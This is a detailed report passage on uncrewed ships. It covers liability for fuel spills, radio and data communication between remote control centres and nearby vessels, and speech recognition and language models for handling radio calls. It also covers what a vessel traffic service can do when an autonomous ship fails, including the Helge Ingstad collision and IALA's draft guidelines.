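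Legal power is of little use if the coastguard cannot reach anyone who can carry out an order. On a conventional ship, an officer can answer the radio, drop the anchor and let a boarding party in. For an uncrewed ship the coastguard needs a contact who can do several things at any hour:

- operate the ship, or connect the coastguard at once with someone who can
- say how much oil is in each tank
- hire tugs and clean-up firms without waiting for approval
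- tell a boarding team how to take control on the spot

The United States already requires ships that need a response plan to enter its waters to name a "qualified individual", an English-speaking person in the country who is available around the clock and has authority to hire responders and commit the owner's money. That person usually can't steer the ship, and the remote operator who can steer it may have no authority to spend money. The master, wherever they are, has some of both powers, because the 1989 Salvage Convention allows the master to sign a salvage contract for the owner. If a separate company runs the ROC, it would be wise to agree in writing, before any leak, who may commit money and how much.

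The Code calls for reliable communication between the ROC and third parties, and for procedures to connect with help ashore in an emergency. It does not require a named contact with these powers. Even a good contact cannot help if the data link is down, so the last item on the list may be the most important. If a boarding team finds locked doors and no control panel, it has to wait for a technician while oil keeps leaking.

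### Who pays for the damage

The Bunkers Convention of 2001 makes the owner of a dry cargo ship liable for damage from the ship's fuel oil, without proof of fault. A fisherman whose nets are ruined therefore need not show whether the software, the operator or a sensor failed.

The owner escapes liability in only a few cases. One is when the damage was caused wholly by a third party who intended it, which could include a hacker who opened the valves. But if the company had ignored a known weakness in its systems, claimants could argue that the hacker did not wholly cause the damage. A software supplier's honest mistake gives the owner no defence.

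Compensation for a fuel spill is usually capped, because the shipowner can limit total liability under whichever regime applies. Ships of more than 1,000 gross tonnage must have insurance, and claimants can sue the insurer directly. Under the current international limits for property claims, the owner of a ship of 5,000 gross tonnage would owe at most 3.32 million special drawing rights (a unit of account), or between four and five million US dollars. The international funds that top up compensation after tanker spills do not cover fuel spilled by other ships.

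Under this convention, "shipowner" includes the registered owner, the manager, the operator and a charterer who has taken over the full running of the ship. Claimants can demand the full amount from any of them. The convention doesn't define "manager" or "operator", so a separate company that runs the ROC may or may not count as either. A company that decides when the ship sails and who is on watch looks very much like an operator, while one that supplies desks and staff on the owner's instructions looks more like a contractor. The Code requires the division of tasks to be documented, and those documents could become evidence of which role the company has.

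A remote operator is not an "operator" in this sense, despite the job title. But the Bunkers Convention does not protect employees from claims under national law, so in some countries a claimant could sue a remote operator personally, though in practice claimants will nearly always prefer to claim against the insurer.

Oil tankers come under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, which protects individuals more. Only the registered owner is liable, and the convention bars claims for pollution damage against the owner's employees, the crew, managers, operators and anyone else who "performs services for the ship". A remote operator would almost certainly fall into one of these groups. People in these groups lose this protection only if they caused the damage intentionally or recklessly.

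A software supplier might too, if maintaining a navigation system counts as a service for the ship. A similar question arose after the tanker *Prestige* sank in 2002, when Spain sued the classification society that had certified it. In 2008 a judge in New York held that the society had performed services for the ship, but an appeal court set the ruling aside a year later. Selling a finished product fits the wording less well than inspecting a ship does, while sending weekly updates and monitoring the system remotely probably fit it better.

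Owners who have paid can try to recover the money from the supplier, and both conventions preserve their right to do so. They will have to prove that the software was at fault, and the data that the Code requires ships to keep would help. Their success will also depend on the contract, which may cap the supplier's liability well below the cost of a spill. The European Union's new product liability directive covers software as a product if it is placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates only individuals, and not for property they use exclusively for work. It would therefore not cover a coastguard's clean-up costs or the fisherman's nets.

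### Less oil on board

The strongest reason not to worry too much about pollution is that many of these ships carry little or no oil. *Yara Birkeland* and the two ASKO vessels run on batteries, so a hole in the hull would release no fuel oil. Survey vessels such as *Reach Remote 1* replace much larger ships. The argument is sound for short coastal routes, where crewless cargo ships are likely to appear first.

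Battery power is limited by distance. *Yara Birkeland* has a battery of about 7 megawatt-hours, enough for a crossing of seven miles. A ship that burns 300 tonnes of fuel on an ocean passage gets about 1,500 megawatt-hours of useful work from it, more than 200 such batteries could hold. Uncrewed ships could save companies a good deal of crew time on long passages, but if they spread to the oceans, they will probably carry liquid fuel.

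Ordinary cargo ships, not only tankers, can cause serious oil spills. In July 2009 the bulk carrier *Full City* ran aground near Langesund, a few miles from Brevik, and lost roughly 300 tonnes of fuel oil along that coast. In 2020 the *Wakashio*, a bulk carrier with nearly 4,000 tonnes of fuel, grounded off Mauritius and spilled about 1,000 tonnes. The main leak came twelve days after the grounding. Both ships had crews, so these cases are not evidence of how an uncrewed ship would have done.

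The safety committee approved interim guidelines in May 2026 for ships that burn ammonia from their own cargo, MarineLink reports. Unlike oil, ammonia leaves no slick, but it is poisonous to people and fish. An uncrewed ship would have an advantage in a leak because nobody aboard would breathe the gas. The cameras that look for oil would be useless, though, so the ship would need gas detectors, as well as a way to warn boats downwind.

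Small ships also have fewer duties. Below 400 gross tonnage, a ship other than a tanker needs no oil pollution emergency plan under MARPOL, and up to 1,000 it needs no insurance under the Bunkers Convention. A fleet of small diesel vessels could therefore leave coastal states with more spills from ships that have no plan and no insurer, even if each ship carries less oil. A full response plan would be excessive for a battery ship on a short crossing. A sensible rule for uncrewed ships would base the threshold on the amount and type of fuel on board, not on tonnage alone.

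## How does a ship without a crew talk to other ships and to traffic centres?

When people nearby call a ship on the radio, they expect somebody to answer, whether the ship is leaking oil or just crossing a ferry's path. They usually don't need to call, because officers learn most of what they want to know about another ship from its lights, signals and movements.

### How crews exchange information now

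At night a ship's lights show which way it is pointing, with red on the port side, green on the starboard side and white on the masts and stern. Extra lights, or black shapes by day, mean it is fishing, at anchor or "not under command", COLREG's term for a ship that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require. One short blast on the horn means the ship is turning to starboard, two mean it is turning to port, and five or more mean its officer doubts whether the other ship is doing enough to avoid a collision. Software can easily operate lights and a horn, but interpreting another ship's horn is harder because the software has to work out which ship sounded it.

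The automatic identification system (AIS) broadcasts a ship's identity, type, position, course, speed and status every few seconds when the ship is under way. SOLAS requires it on all passenger ships, on other ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, and on cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on domestic voyages. Officers enter the status and destination by hand, so these are sometimes out of date. On an uncrewed ship, the remote operator or the software has to keep them current.

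For anything else, crews use VHF, the short-range marine radio. *Automation Transparency For Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Through Conversational User Interfaces* (Hodne and Skåden, 2022), a master's thesis in design, explains how it works. Radios are tuned by default to channel 16, which is for distress signals and routine calls, and everyone in range hears every transmission on it. An officer can also use digital selective calling to call one ship by its number and then talk on another channel.

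IMO has published standard phrases for these conversations since 2001. They avoid synonyms and contractions, and a speaker can start with a marker such as "question" or "intention" to show what kind of message follows. Officers have to know the phrases but don't have to use them. Hodne and Skåden cite a 2013 study of 168 hours of recorded radio traffic between a traffic centre and ships. It found that people rarely used the phrases but seldom misunderstood each other. Software therefore can't rely on callers using the standard phrases.

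Crews also settle informally who passes where. A 2020 study that the thesis cites found that ferries outside Ålesund often departed from COLREG to avoid a possible collision, and some officers give way to a larger vessel when they have no duty to. Radio helps to clear up such cases, but Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has long warned against relying on VHF to avoid collisions, partly because an officer may reach an agreement with the wrong ship.

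### A call to the container ship

Suppose the officer on a ferry near Brevik calls the uncrewed container ship from Herøya. The table shows the call's path to the ROC and back.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ferry's officer speaks and the container ship's antenna picks up the signal | Someone else transmits at the same time |
| 2 | Equipment on board turns the sound into data | Noise suppression cuts off a quiet syllable |
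| 3 | The data link carries it ashore | The sound arrives late or with gaps |
| 4 | The remote operator hears it | The operator is listening to another ship |
| 5 | The operator presses a key and answers | The answer goes to the wrong ship's radio |
| 6 | The container ship's radio transmits the answer | The first word is lost, or the ferry's officer is already repeating the call |

Under IMO's MASS Code, a remote control station should be able to monitor what the ship receives and transmits, and to communicate through the ship. It has to go through the ship because VHF reaches little farther than the horizon. IMO's formula for a coastal station gives the range as 2.5 × (√H + √h) nautical miles, where H and h are the heights of the two antennas in metres. A station antenna at 100 metres can reach a ship's antenna at 4 metres from 30 nautical miles away, but a ROC is often much farther than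 that from its ships.

The ship travels only a few metres during the link's delay, but this delay can disrupt a conversation. Only one person at a time can speak on a VHF channel, and someone holding down the transmit key can't hear anyone else. A caller who gets no reply within the usual second or two may start again just as the operator's answer goes out. If the ship's transmitter starts half a second late, "Do not cross ahead of me" could reach the ferry as "cross ahead of me". A short pause after pressing the key, or equipment that holds back the speech until the transmitter is ready, would prevent this.

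### Several ships on one headset

An operator responsible for several ships has to listen to all their radios. Hodne and Skåden describe the worry that one person might have to monitor and answer radio traffic for six ships at once. They quote an earlier interview study in which people in the field expected this to be chaotic and wondered how many vessels one person could talk to.

A rough calculation suggests that an operator monitoring several ships' radios could easily miss calls. Suppose the ships are in different waters and someone is speaking on each ship's channel 10 per cent of the time, an invented figure. When a call comes in for one ship, an operator with three ships has a 19 per cent chance of hearing someone on at least one other radio. With six ships, the chance is 41 per cent. Most of this talk has nothing to do with the operator's ships, but they have to listen to find that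 out. A recording of the last minute from each radio would let them replay what they missed, but this would add more delay.

An operator responsible for several ships close together hears the same call through several radios, with slight delays between them. It may also be unclear which ship the caller means, because a spoken VHF call carries no automatic identification. A yachtsman who can't read the ship's name will call it something like "the blue ship off the lighthouse". An officer on the bridge knows whether that is their own ship, but an operator with two blue ships in the same fjord has to check the chart. If the operator guesses wrong, the yachtsman will expect one ship to do what the operator has agreed for the other.

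Callers may also wrongly assume that they are speaking to an officer on the bridge and ask, for example, whether the officer can see the kayak under the bow. The operator should make clear that they are ashore whenever the answer depends on it. Language is also a difficulty because people in small boats near Brevik may well call in Norwegian, although SOLAS makes English the normal language for radio calls between ships.

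These difficulties may tempt operators to avoid the radio altogether. According to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, operators often make decisions without contacting nearby vessels directly, which adds to confusion and misunderstanding.

### When the ship's radio works but the link is down

If the data link fails, the container ship's VHF set still receives calls, and its AIS still broadcasts a normal position, course and speed. The ship appears to the ferry's officer to be working normally, but nobody answers the call. The officer could easily conclude that the crew are asleep or ignoring it.

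If a ship loses contact with its operator, it could broadcast a recorded announcement by radio that gives its name and position, reports the lost contact, and states what the ship will do next. It could also send the same text over AIS. The announcement has to match the fallback state that the ship has actually entered, and it shouldn't repeat so often that it blocks the channel.

The ship should also show the lights for "not under command" if its navigation system has failed as well and can't avoid other vessels. While the system can still avoid them, the ship doesn't meet COLREG's definition, and the lights would mislead others into thinking it can't keep out of their way.

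If the link to the ship fails, the operator can phone the traffic centre, which can warn ships in the area, or speak over a coastal VHF station if the company has access to one within range. The Code's chapters on connectivity and remote operations state that operators should know the status of the link, but they don't specify what someone calling the ship should hear when the link fails.

### Sending data instead of speech

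In May 2026 IMO brought the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES) into its rules. VDES includes AIS and adds three ways to send data.

| Part of VDES | What it carries | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| AIS | Identity, position, course, speed and safety-related information | First |
| Application-specific messages | Short messages in fixed formats, such as weather, a closed area or a route | Second |
| Terrestrial data exchange | Larger amounts of data between ships, or between ship and shore | Third |
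| Satellite data exchange | The same by satellite, beyond the range of shore stations | Fourth |

The most useful addition for collision avoidance is probably the planned route. An AIS report gives a ship's present course but not where it will turn. If a ship at 12 knots turns 30 degrees at a waypoint, a position projected from its old course will be off by about 575 metres three minutes after the turn. A short route message contains a start time, a duration and a list of waypoints. Fuller formats add the planned speed, the radius of each turn and how far the ship may stray to either side of the route.

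When a ship without a crew broadcasts its planned route, a traffic centre can check the route for conflicts, and the crews of other ships can see it on their charts. But the ship may have to leave the route, for example to avoid a yacht, and a crew relying on it may then be wrong about where the ship is heading unless the ship immediately sends a new one. COLREG still applies, so a ship can't gain right of way by broadcasting that it intends to go first.

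Attackers may also forge route messages. VDES equipment should be able to check a digital signature that proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. This check helps only if the sender signs its messages, so software that steers a ship should treat an unsigned route as possibly forged.

Written messages might also suit people better in some cases. Hodne and Skåden describe a 2014 simulator study with four watch officers and five cadets, who found written navigational instructions less stressful than spoken ones because they didn't have to respond immediately. Text also stays on the screen, and an operator with several ships could deal with messages in order of urgency. But text is too slow when two ships are three minutes from a collision.

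Messages between machines can be faster but are harder to share with people. In *Multiple Ships Cooperative Navigation and Collision Avoidance using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), software steering simulated vessels developed its own message code by trial and error and avoided collisions in line with COLREG. All the vessels in that test were cooperating. Officers on a crewed ferry could not read such a code, so the messages would be of no use to them.

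### Who will have only a voice

VDES won't replace voice radio soon. From 1 January 2028 ships may carry it instead of AIS, but they don't have to, so a shipowner with a working AIS set has little reason to buy it. A ship with only AIS will receive an autonomous ship's position but not the messages sent over the channels that VDES adds.

Smaller vessels are harder to communicate with. Many yachts, fishing boats and motorboats are too small to be required to carry AIS, and some have only a handheld VHF radio. A kayaker may have no radio. Cameras and radar also have the most trouble detecting these vessels.

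IALA (2021), the international body for lighthouses, buoys and traffic services, similarly concluded at a workshop with 109 participants from 29 countries that any navigation aids developed for autonomous ships must also be fully compatible with conventional ships. The same standard makes sense for messages, because a container ship that can announce its intentions only over VDES can't reach crews without it, who most need to know them.

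### Can software answer the radio?

Software that could transcribe radio calls would let an operator responsible for six ships read them instead of listening to six radios. If it could also answer, a ship that had lost its link to shore could still reply to calls. Both uses depend on recognising speech through radio noise.

*SeaAlert* (2026) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on synthetic distress calls. The researchers had a speech generator read out written messages in 109 voices and added noise modelled on recordings of real marine VHF. Whisper's word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) averaged 29.6 per cent with medium noise and 36.2 per cent with heavy noise.

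That is far too many errors for an agreement between ships. If the meaning of a message depended on three words, such as a ship's name, "astern" and "port", and every word had the same independent chance of being wrong, the software would get all three right only about 35 per cent of the time with medium noise and 26 per cent with heavy noise. Real errors are not spread so evenly, and they probably fall more often on the words that matter most. *AI Meets Maritime Training* (2025) notes that the standard version of Whisper has particular trouble with the names of ports and places. *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024) found that off-the-shelf models struggled most with specialised words, including digits, which make up much of a ship's reported position and speed.

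Training speech recognition models on relevant recordings reduces errors. In the police study, models trained on police radio made fewer mistakes with specialised words, and a larger share of their remaining errors involved words like "a" and "the", as with human transcribers. The maritime training project adapted Whisper to recordings from Singapore with various South-East Asian accents. Newer general models should also do better than Whisper, which dates from 2022. But the *SeaAlert* calls were clean synthetic speech with added noise, and a frightened skipper shouting over an engine may be harder to transcribe.

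A more basic problem is that some models can't label a passage as unintelligible. According to the police study, Whisper is one of them and may produce a plausible sentence instead. An officer who misses a word asks the caller to repeat it. Software that answers the radio needs to do the same, but designers would have to set the threshold for asking with care, because the models in the study that could label passages as unintelligible often did so wrongly.

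A ship without a crew must interpret radio messages as well as recognise the words in them. *VTS-LLM* (2025) describes a language model that answers typed questions from traffic centre operators, such as which vessels are at risk. It scored 89.7 per cent on questions in formal language, 77.8 per cent on the style that operators use at work and 72.6 per cent on short commands, the clipped style that people use on the radio. Because the questions were typed, radio noise did not cause the lower scores.

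Hodne and Skåden tested how nine ship officers and traffic centre operators would respond to such a system. They gave the language model GPT-3 written descriptions of an autonomous ship's surroundings, and it answered questions about what the ship was doing and why. The scenarios were adapted from real accidents, including the 2021 collision between *Scot Carrier* and *Karin Høj*. The participants felt that the answers gave them situational awareness. That is encouraging, but a fluent answer can create this feeling even when it is wrong. Today's language models are much better than GPT-3, so they give fewer wrong answers, but the wrong answers they do give are more convincing.

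A sensible first step would be to let software transcribe calls, flag those that mention the operator's ships, and answer simple questions, such as "What is your speed?", with data straight from the navigation system. If a call proposes which ship should give way, the software should pass it to a person.

### Should the ship announce that nobody is aboard?

Hodne and Skåden list suggested ways to mark autonomous ships, such as special symbols on AIS and electronic charts, and lights on the superstructure that show what the ship is about to do. One small city ferry design has animated signs for the same purpose. Hodne and Skåden also report, from earlier work with colleagues, that other crews' trust depends most on how the ship moves, and that a ferry's officer learns more from an early and obvious turn than from any sign.

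The main argument for a label is that it corrects false expectations. A crew who know that nobody is aboard won't wait for a wave from the bridge wing or rely on an informal courtesy that the software isn't programmed to follow. They may also keep a greater distance. The argument against a label is that some people may take advantage of it. A motorboat driver who learns that autonomous ships always stop may cut across their bows more often. Simulator trials can compare the two effects by giving crews the same encounter with and without a label and measuring how close they pass.

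A nearby officer needs to know whether someone can answer a ship's radio, whether that person can steer the ship and whether anyone aboard can take a line. The ship should probably announce this instead of "autonomous", because even a ship with a full crew can be autonomous. A short AIS text could carry this information and change when the link to shore fails.

A special light would be harder to introduce. The Code's chapter on navigation does not provide for one, and COLREG allows additional lights at night only if nobody could mistake them for the prescribed ones and they do not interfere with the lookout. IMO would also have to ensure that seafarers everywhere learned what the light meant.

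### A crossing by agreement

Suppose the uncrewed container ship is heading north at 12 knots in open water. A crewed cargo ship approaches from its port side, heading east at the same speed. Both are three nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross, so they will collide in 15 minutes if neither acts. Under COLREG, the cargo ship has to give way because the container ship is on its starboard side, and the container ship should keep its course and speed.

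The cargo ship's officer would normally turn to starboard and pass behind, but there are fishing boats in that direction. He calls on VHF and proposes to cross ahead if the container ship slows to eight knots. If it slowed at once, the ships would pass about 0.8 miles apart, ignoring the time it takes to lose speed. The distance would be 0.55 miles if it slowed after five minutes, and less than 0.3 miles after ten.

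An agreement is dangerous if only one of the two ships knows about it. If the officer thinks the operator agreed to slow the container ship but the software never gets the order, both ships hold their course and speed until they are very close. It is also risky if the container ship slows to eight knots but the officer did not hear the answer. He may then turn to pass half a mile behind where the ship would have been at 12 knots. After seven and a half minutes at eight knots, the container ship is half a mile behind that position, which is where he is heading.

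| | Before agreeing | While the ships pass | If something changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | That it must give way to this one ship, contrary to the usual rule | To hold eight knots until the cargo ship is clear | When to drop the arrangement and avoid a collision by itself |
| Operator | Which ship is calling, and whether slowing would endanger a ship behind | Whether the cargo ship is keeping its course and speed | When to call again, sound the horn or take over |
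| Cargo ship's crew | That the person who agreed controls the right ship | When the container ship has actually slowed | What the container ship will do if it loses its link |

If the operator only reduced speed by hand, the navigation system might treat the cargo ship as the one that has to give way and plan its next move on that basis. It would be safer to enter the arrangement as an instruction that the system includes in its planning. The *Review* describes an algorithm for communication between autonomous and crewed ships that reached unambiguous solutions in simulations where COLREG allowed more than one interpretation. A shared formal description of this kind could help, but only if a person can translate a radio call into it within seconds.

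The operator should send the speed order first, wait for the ship to confirm it, and only then agree by radio. If the operator agrees first and the link fails before the order arrives, the officer will be relying on an agreement that the ship does not carry out.

In this case the operator may do best to decline, say that the container ship is keeping its course and speed, and ask the officer to slow down. The cargo ship could slow to eight knots and pass behind the container ship at the same distance of 0.8 miles, without turning towards the fishing boats or departing from COLREG. The software would then need no new instruction, and losing the link would not undo the arrangement.

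## What can a vessel traffic service do when an autonomous ship is in trouble?

When an autonomous ship has stopped, strayed from its route or gone silent, the vessel traffic service (VTS) can warn other ships, keep them away and call for help, but it cannot control the autonomous ship. The VTS may be the only party that can see everyone involved and talk to most of them. Other ships cannot agree by radio on how to cross with the autonomous ship unless someone can answer and act for it.

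### What a traffic centre may order

Under IMO's current guidelines, adopted in 2021, a VTS provides information and issues advice, warnings and instructions as it considers necessary. For example, the VTS at Brevik might inform the container ship from Herøya that a ferry is about to leave, warn that the ship is heading for shallow water, advise it to wait until the ferry has passed, or instruct it not to enter the fairway.

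Participating ships must send the reports the VTS requires and take into account what it tells them, according to IALA's *VTS Interaction with a Mix of Conventional, Automated and Autonomous Ships* (2024). A duty to take an instruction into account is weaker than a duty to obey it, so whether a master who ignores one commits an offence depends largely on national law. Under SOLAS, as reproduced in IMO's *Vessel Traffic Services*, a government may make a VTS compulsory only within its territorial sea, and the rule does not affect ships' existing rights in international straits.

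A VTS instruction normally states a result and leaves the manoeuvre to the ship. IMO's previous guidelines, from 1997, explicitly left the course and engine orders to the master or pilot. If the VTS tells a tanker to stay south of a buoy, the master can choose to slow down, turn round or anchor.

In practice, some VTS instructions are close to manoeuvring orders. IALA's draft of September 2024 lists typical exchanges between a VTS and ships, including instructions to alter course or speed and to drop back from another ship. The master still decides how much rudder to use and when.

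A VTS has good reasons not to steer ships. Its operators don't know how quickly a particular ship turns when loaded, their radar may not show a kayak under the bow, and they have many other ships to watch. If the VTS and the bridge both gave helm orders, the orders could contradict each other at a critical moment. The MASS Code's provision that only one location should control a ship at a time supports the same conclusion.

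When a vessel traffic service (VTS) instructs an autonomous ship, someone has to turn the instruction into something the software can use. If the VTS tells a container ship to stay out of a ferry's route until 10:40, the remote operator might enter that route as a closed area with an end time. If the operator is busy with another ship, the software doesn't receive the instruction and the ship carries on as before. An officer on the bridge could start slowing down as soon as they heard the instruction.

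### How the centre at Fedje lost track of a frigate

A VTS can't respond to a danger its operator hasn't noticed. In the early hours of 8 November 2018, the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* was heading south through the Hjeltefjord, near Bergen, at about 17 knots. The loaded tanker *Sola TS* had just left the Sture terminal and was heading north at about 7 knots. Both ships had crews, the tanker had a pilot on board, and the traffic centre at Fedje was responsible for the area.

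The frigate had reported to the centre on its way in, but it was not broadcasting its position on AIS, and the operator did not keep track of it afterwards. When the tanker's pilot asked which ship was coming towards him, the operator at first could not say. The operator suggested that it might be *Helge Ingstad* little more than a minute before the collision.

The pilot called the frigate and asked it to turn to starboard. The frigate's bridge team had mistaken the brightly lit tanker for a stationary object near the terminal and thought the call came from another ship. The ships collided just after four o'clock. Everyone survived, but the frigate later sank.

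Norway's Accident Investigation Board found failings on both ships and at the traffic centre. The Norwegian Coastal Administration had not done enough in staffing, technology or organisation to ensure that someone monitored the traffic properly. The centre's plotting and alarm system was poorly suited to the work. The operator therefore lacked an overview of the traffic, and the centre did not give the ships timely information or organise the traffic so that the tanker could leave safely.

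The two ships were closing at 24 knots, or about 740 metres a minute. Five minutes before the collision they were two nautical miles apart, so a warning then would probably have left either ship enough room to avoid the other.

An autonomous cargo ship would normally broadcast on AIS, so a traffic centre should find it easier to identify than the frigate. But the investigators' criticism of the monitoring applies to any kind of ship. A VTS operator with 20 ships on the screen may not notice that one of them has slowed from seven knots to two, especially if the system raises no alarm. A company should therefore not count on the VTS as a second lookout for its ROC.

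### What IALA has drafted

Since March 2021, IALA has been working on guidance for vessel traffic services that deal with autonomous ships. It became an intergovernmental organisation in August 2024, but its standards remain non-mandatory, according to IALA's *Technical Documents Catalogue* (2026). Even a finished guideline would therefore not give traffic centres new legal powers.

The earliest of the three drafts compared below is IALA's *Provision of VTS to Autonomous and Conventional Ships*, from 2023. IALA's VTS committee discussed the second in September 2024, and the third went to IALA's Council that December.

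| | 2023 | September 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine contact | By voice or data, with the same meaning either way | The same, with a list of typical exchanges from arrival to departure | By both voice and data |
| What the VTS should know about the ship | Who or what is in command, which the ship is expected to broadcast | Who is in command, how to reach them, the degree of autonomy and which ROC has control | Who is in command and how to reach them |
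| Developing unsafe situations | Seven kinds, such as a ship with defects or at risk of grounding | Examples of questions, warnings and instructions | A general aim of responding to them |
| Containing a ship | A heading with no text | No separate provision | No separate provision |
| Instructing a ROC to take control | A heading with no text | Left out | Left out |
| Emergencies | One of the seven kinds of unsafe situation | A provisional paragraph on training, risk tools and automatic alerts | One sentence on reviewing internal procedures |

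The drafts became clearer about routine contact but covered emergencies in less detail. The provisional paragraph of September 2024 called for training VTS operators to manage emergencies that need immediate human judgement and to coordinate with ROCs. By December, all that remained was a statement that centres should consider whether their emergency procedures reflect the mix of ships.

IALA's December version usefully adds that the VTS should be able to receive and display information from the ROC when the ROC has lost contact with its ship. The ROC could then tell the VTS which fallback state to expect. However, in the September draft the VTS was supposed to know which of several ROCs was in command at any time, while in the December version it should know when more than one ROC may control the ship. The VTS display should still show whether a master or a ROC is in command, but the label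 "ROC" doesn't give the operator the name and phone number they need.

The 2023 draft has no text under the headings that raise the hardest questions. Containing a ship could mean keeping it inside a safe area, keeping other ships out, or stopping it. A VTS can already do some of this, and the September draft's list of instructions includes setting up safety or exclusion zones.

The other heading was about instructing a ROC to take control of a "MASS 4", a term from an older IMO scale on which the fourth degree was a fully autonomous ship that makes its own decisions. By giving this instruction, the VTS would be choosing who steers, and it may not know enough to choose well. The instruction appears to fit the rule that an instruction states a result only because the VTS would not be choosing a course. Suppose the container ship's software turns sharply to avoid a rowing boat that the radar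 on shore does not show. If the turn alarms the VTS operator, who tells the ROC to take over, the remote operator would interrupt a correct manoeuvre before having had time to understand the traffic.

It would be safer for the VTS to ask what the ship is doing and instruct it to stay clear of a particular ship or area. The ROC can then decide whether to leave the software in control. An instruction to take control makes more sense when the software has plainly failed and the ROC hasn't noticed, but even then a warning would probably have the same effect.

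### No final guideline yet

The Council did not approve the December draft. IALA's *Update on additional guidance on interaction between VTS and participating ships* (2025) reports that some Council members preferred one combined guideline with annexes to a separate guideline from each committee. The VTS committee noted "with concern" that these members objected to the form, not the content. It then suspended its work on autonomous ships because the advisory panel had asked for a pause until IALA agreed on an overarching recommendation.

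The committee still saw a critical need for guidance, so it started a new text about interaction between a VTS and ships in general. This was a sensible workaround, since a VTS centre also needs to know whom to call on a crewed ship with a lot of automation. But a general text is less likely to cover ships with nobody aboard.

IALA apparently still had no final guideline on the subject in September 2026. The papers for that month's meeting, listed in IALA's *Committee* (2026), included a draft guideline on what autonomous ships mean for coastal states and a Korea Coast Guard paper on bringing them safely into VTS areas. The committee's later results, listed in IALA's *Documents to be approved* (2026), include neither a MASS guideline nor a finished version of the December draft.

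Work on data exchange has gone faster. IALA's *Guidelines* lists a new guideline on digital communications for traffic centres, dated 11 June 2026. In September the committee approved new versions of its specifications for exchanging routes and for traffic clearance, the service a VTS uses to permit a ship to proceed, set conditions or refuse. Traffic centres are therefore getting international guidance on sending messages to autonomous ships before they get guidance on what to do if one breaks down.

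### A port call without a crew

Most exchanges between a ship and a VTS during a port call are predictable. IALA's list begins before arrival, when the ship sends its details and the VTS checks that they are complete. When the ship enters the VTS area, it reports its route, and the VTS asks about defects and tells it about traffic, its berth and any need for a pilot. Software could handle nearly all of this with data from the ship's own systems.

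Other exchanges rely on a crew being aboard. The VTS may ask a ship to report when it has let go its last mooring line, or tell it that its anchor is dragging and ask it to check. A remote operator needs a camera or sensor on the mooring lines and anchor chain to answer. The list also includes VTS support for a ship when a key member of the bridge team is unexpectedly unable to work. If the person who falls ill is in the ROC, they may be responsible for several ships in different countries, and each VTS will see only the ships in its own area.

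If the VTS has to close the fairway in an emergency, it can hold a ship at the quay by refusing digital clearance, which the ship's software can require before starting. But an automatic receipt shows only that a message arrived. IALA's 2023 draft mentioned both automatic acknowledgement and keeping a human in the loop, but did not specify when a person has to confirm. An automatic receipt may be enough for a change of berth, but when the VTS orders a ship to stay clear of another that is on fire, it should know that a person has read the order.

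Other ships can't overhear a data message as they can a VHF call. If the VTS sends the container ship a new route by data, the ferry's crew may not know, so the December draft suggests using voice and data in parallel.

Trials of digital port calls have mostly involved crewed ships. In the EU co-financed Sea Traffic Management validation project, which ended in 2019, some 300 ships and 13 ports exchanged routes or port-call times. The project showed that ships and ports from different companies can share such data, but the ships had crews who could notice when a message made no sense.

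There is much less evidence on how VTS operators would cope with an autonomous ship in trouble. IALA's drafts cite no experiments on this and rely on the committee's professional judgement. In September 2024, the plan was to revise the guidance later using practical experience and test results. The traffic centre operators in Hodne and Skåden's trial only questioned a language model and didn't have to manage any traffic.

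A more useful trial would connect a simulated traffic centre to a simulated ROC and stop a ship without warning. Researchers could measure how long the VTS operator took to notice, reach the right person and warn the other ships, first with a working data link and then without one.

### Half an hour in a fairway

Suppose the 80-metre container ship is travelling at seven knots in a fairway 200 metres wide when its steering fails. Its fallback state is to stop by running the propeller astern. A tanker is approaching at 10 knots, 2.5 nautical miles from where the container ship will stop. A ferry is about to leave its quay, and the nearest free tug is four miles away. The times and distances are invented.

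| Minute | What the VTS sees or hears | What the VTS does | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A ship at seven knots | Nothing yet | The ship alerts the ROC and begins to stop |
| 1 | Five knots, which could be an ordinary manoeuvre | Keeps watching | The remote operator reads the alarm |
| 2 | Two knots, with no reason to slow down | Calls the ship by VHF and asks what is wrong | The remote operator answers that the steering has failed |
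| 3 | The ship lying still in the fairway | Warns all ships and instructs the tanker not to pass a certain buoy | The tanker's master and pilot start to slow down |
| 4 | The ferry asking to leave | Refuses clearance | The ferry's master waits at the quay |
| 5 | The stopped ship drifting sideways at half a knot | Instructs it to stay out of the shallows and asks about a tug | The remote operator drops the anchor, and the company hires the tug |
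| 29 | The tug arriving | Keeps the fairway closed | The tug's crew attach a line and tow the ship to a waiting area |

In the third minute, the tanker is the most urgent problem. If it needs up to 1.5 miles to stop, it must begin stopping within six minutes of the fault, so the warning in minute 3 leaves its master three minutes to spare. If the VTS operator had noticed only in minute 7, the tanker would have been 1.3 miles away and perhaps unable to stop in time. The container ship, lying across the middle of the fairway, would leave only 60 metres of water at either end.

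The VTS never tells the tanker how to slow down. A tanker loses much of its steering when its propeller runs astern, so its master and pilot may prefer to reduce speed gradually, or to turn while there is room. The VTS also doesn't tell the ROC how to keep the autonomous ship out of the shallows. At half a knot the ship drifts about 15 metres a minute, which would take it from the middle to the edge of the fairway in six or seven minutes. The operator might use a bow thruster if the ship has one, but otherwise has little choice except to anchor, even though the ship would then stay in the way of other traffic.

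The VTS operator should first ask the ROC questions that the remote operator can answer before fully understanding the fault: whether the ship can move, whether the anchor is ready, whether anyone is on board, and whether there is dangerous cargo. If the company refuses to pay for a tug, the VTS may have to turn to the harbour master or the coastguard, since in many countries an authority other than the VTS has the power to order a tow.

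If the data link has failed too, the VHF call in minute 2 gets no answer, and the VTS operator has to find the ROC's number and phone it. For a few minutes, the VTS knows more about the ship than the ROC does, because it can see on radar that the ship has stopped, while the people in the ROC know only where it was when they lost contact. But the VTS still needs the ROC to tell it which fallback state the ship should be in. Instructing the ROC to take control would achieve nothing, since it has no way of reaching the ship.

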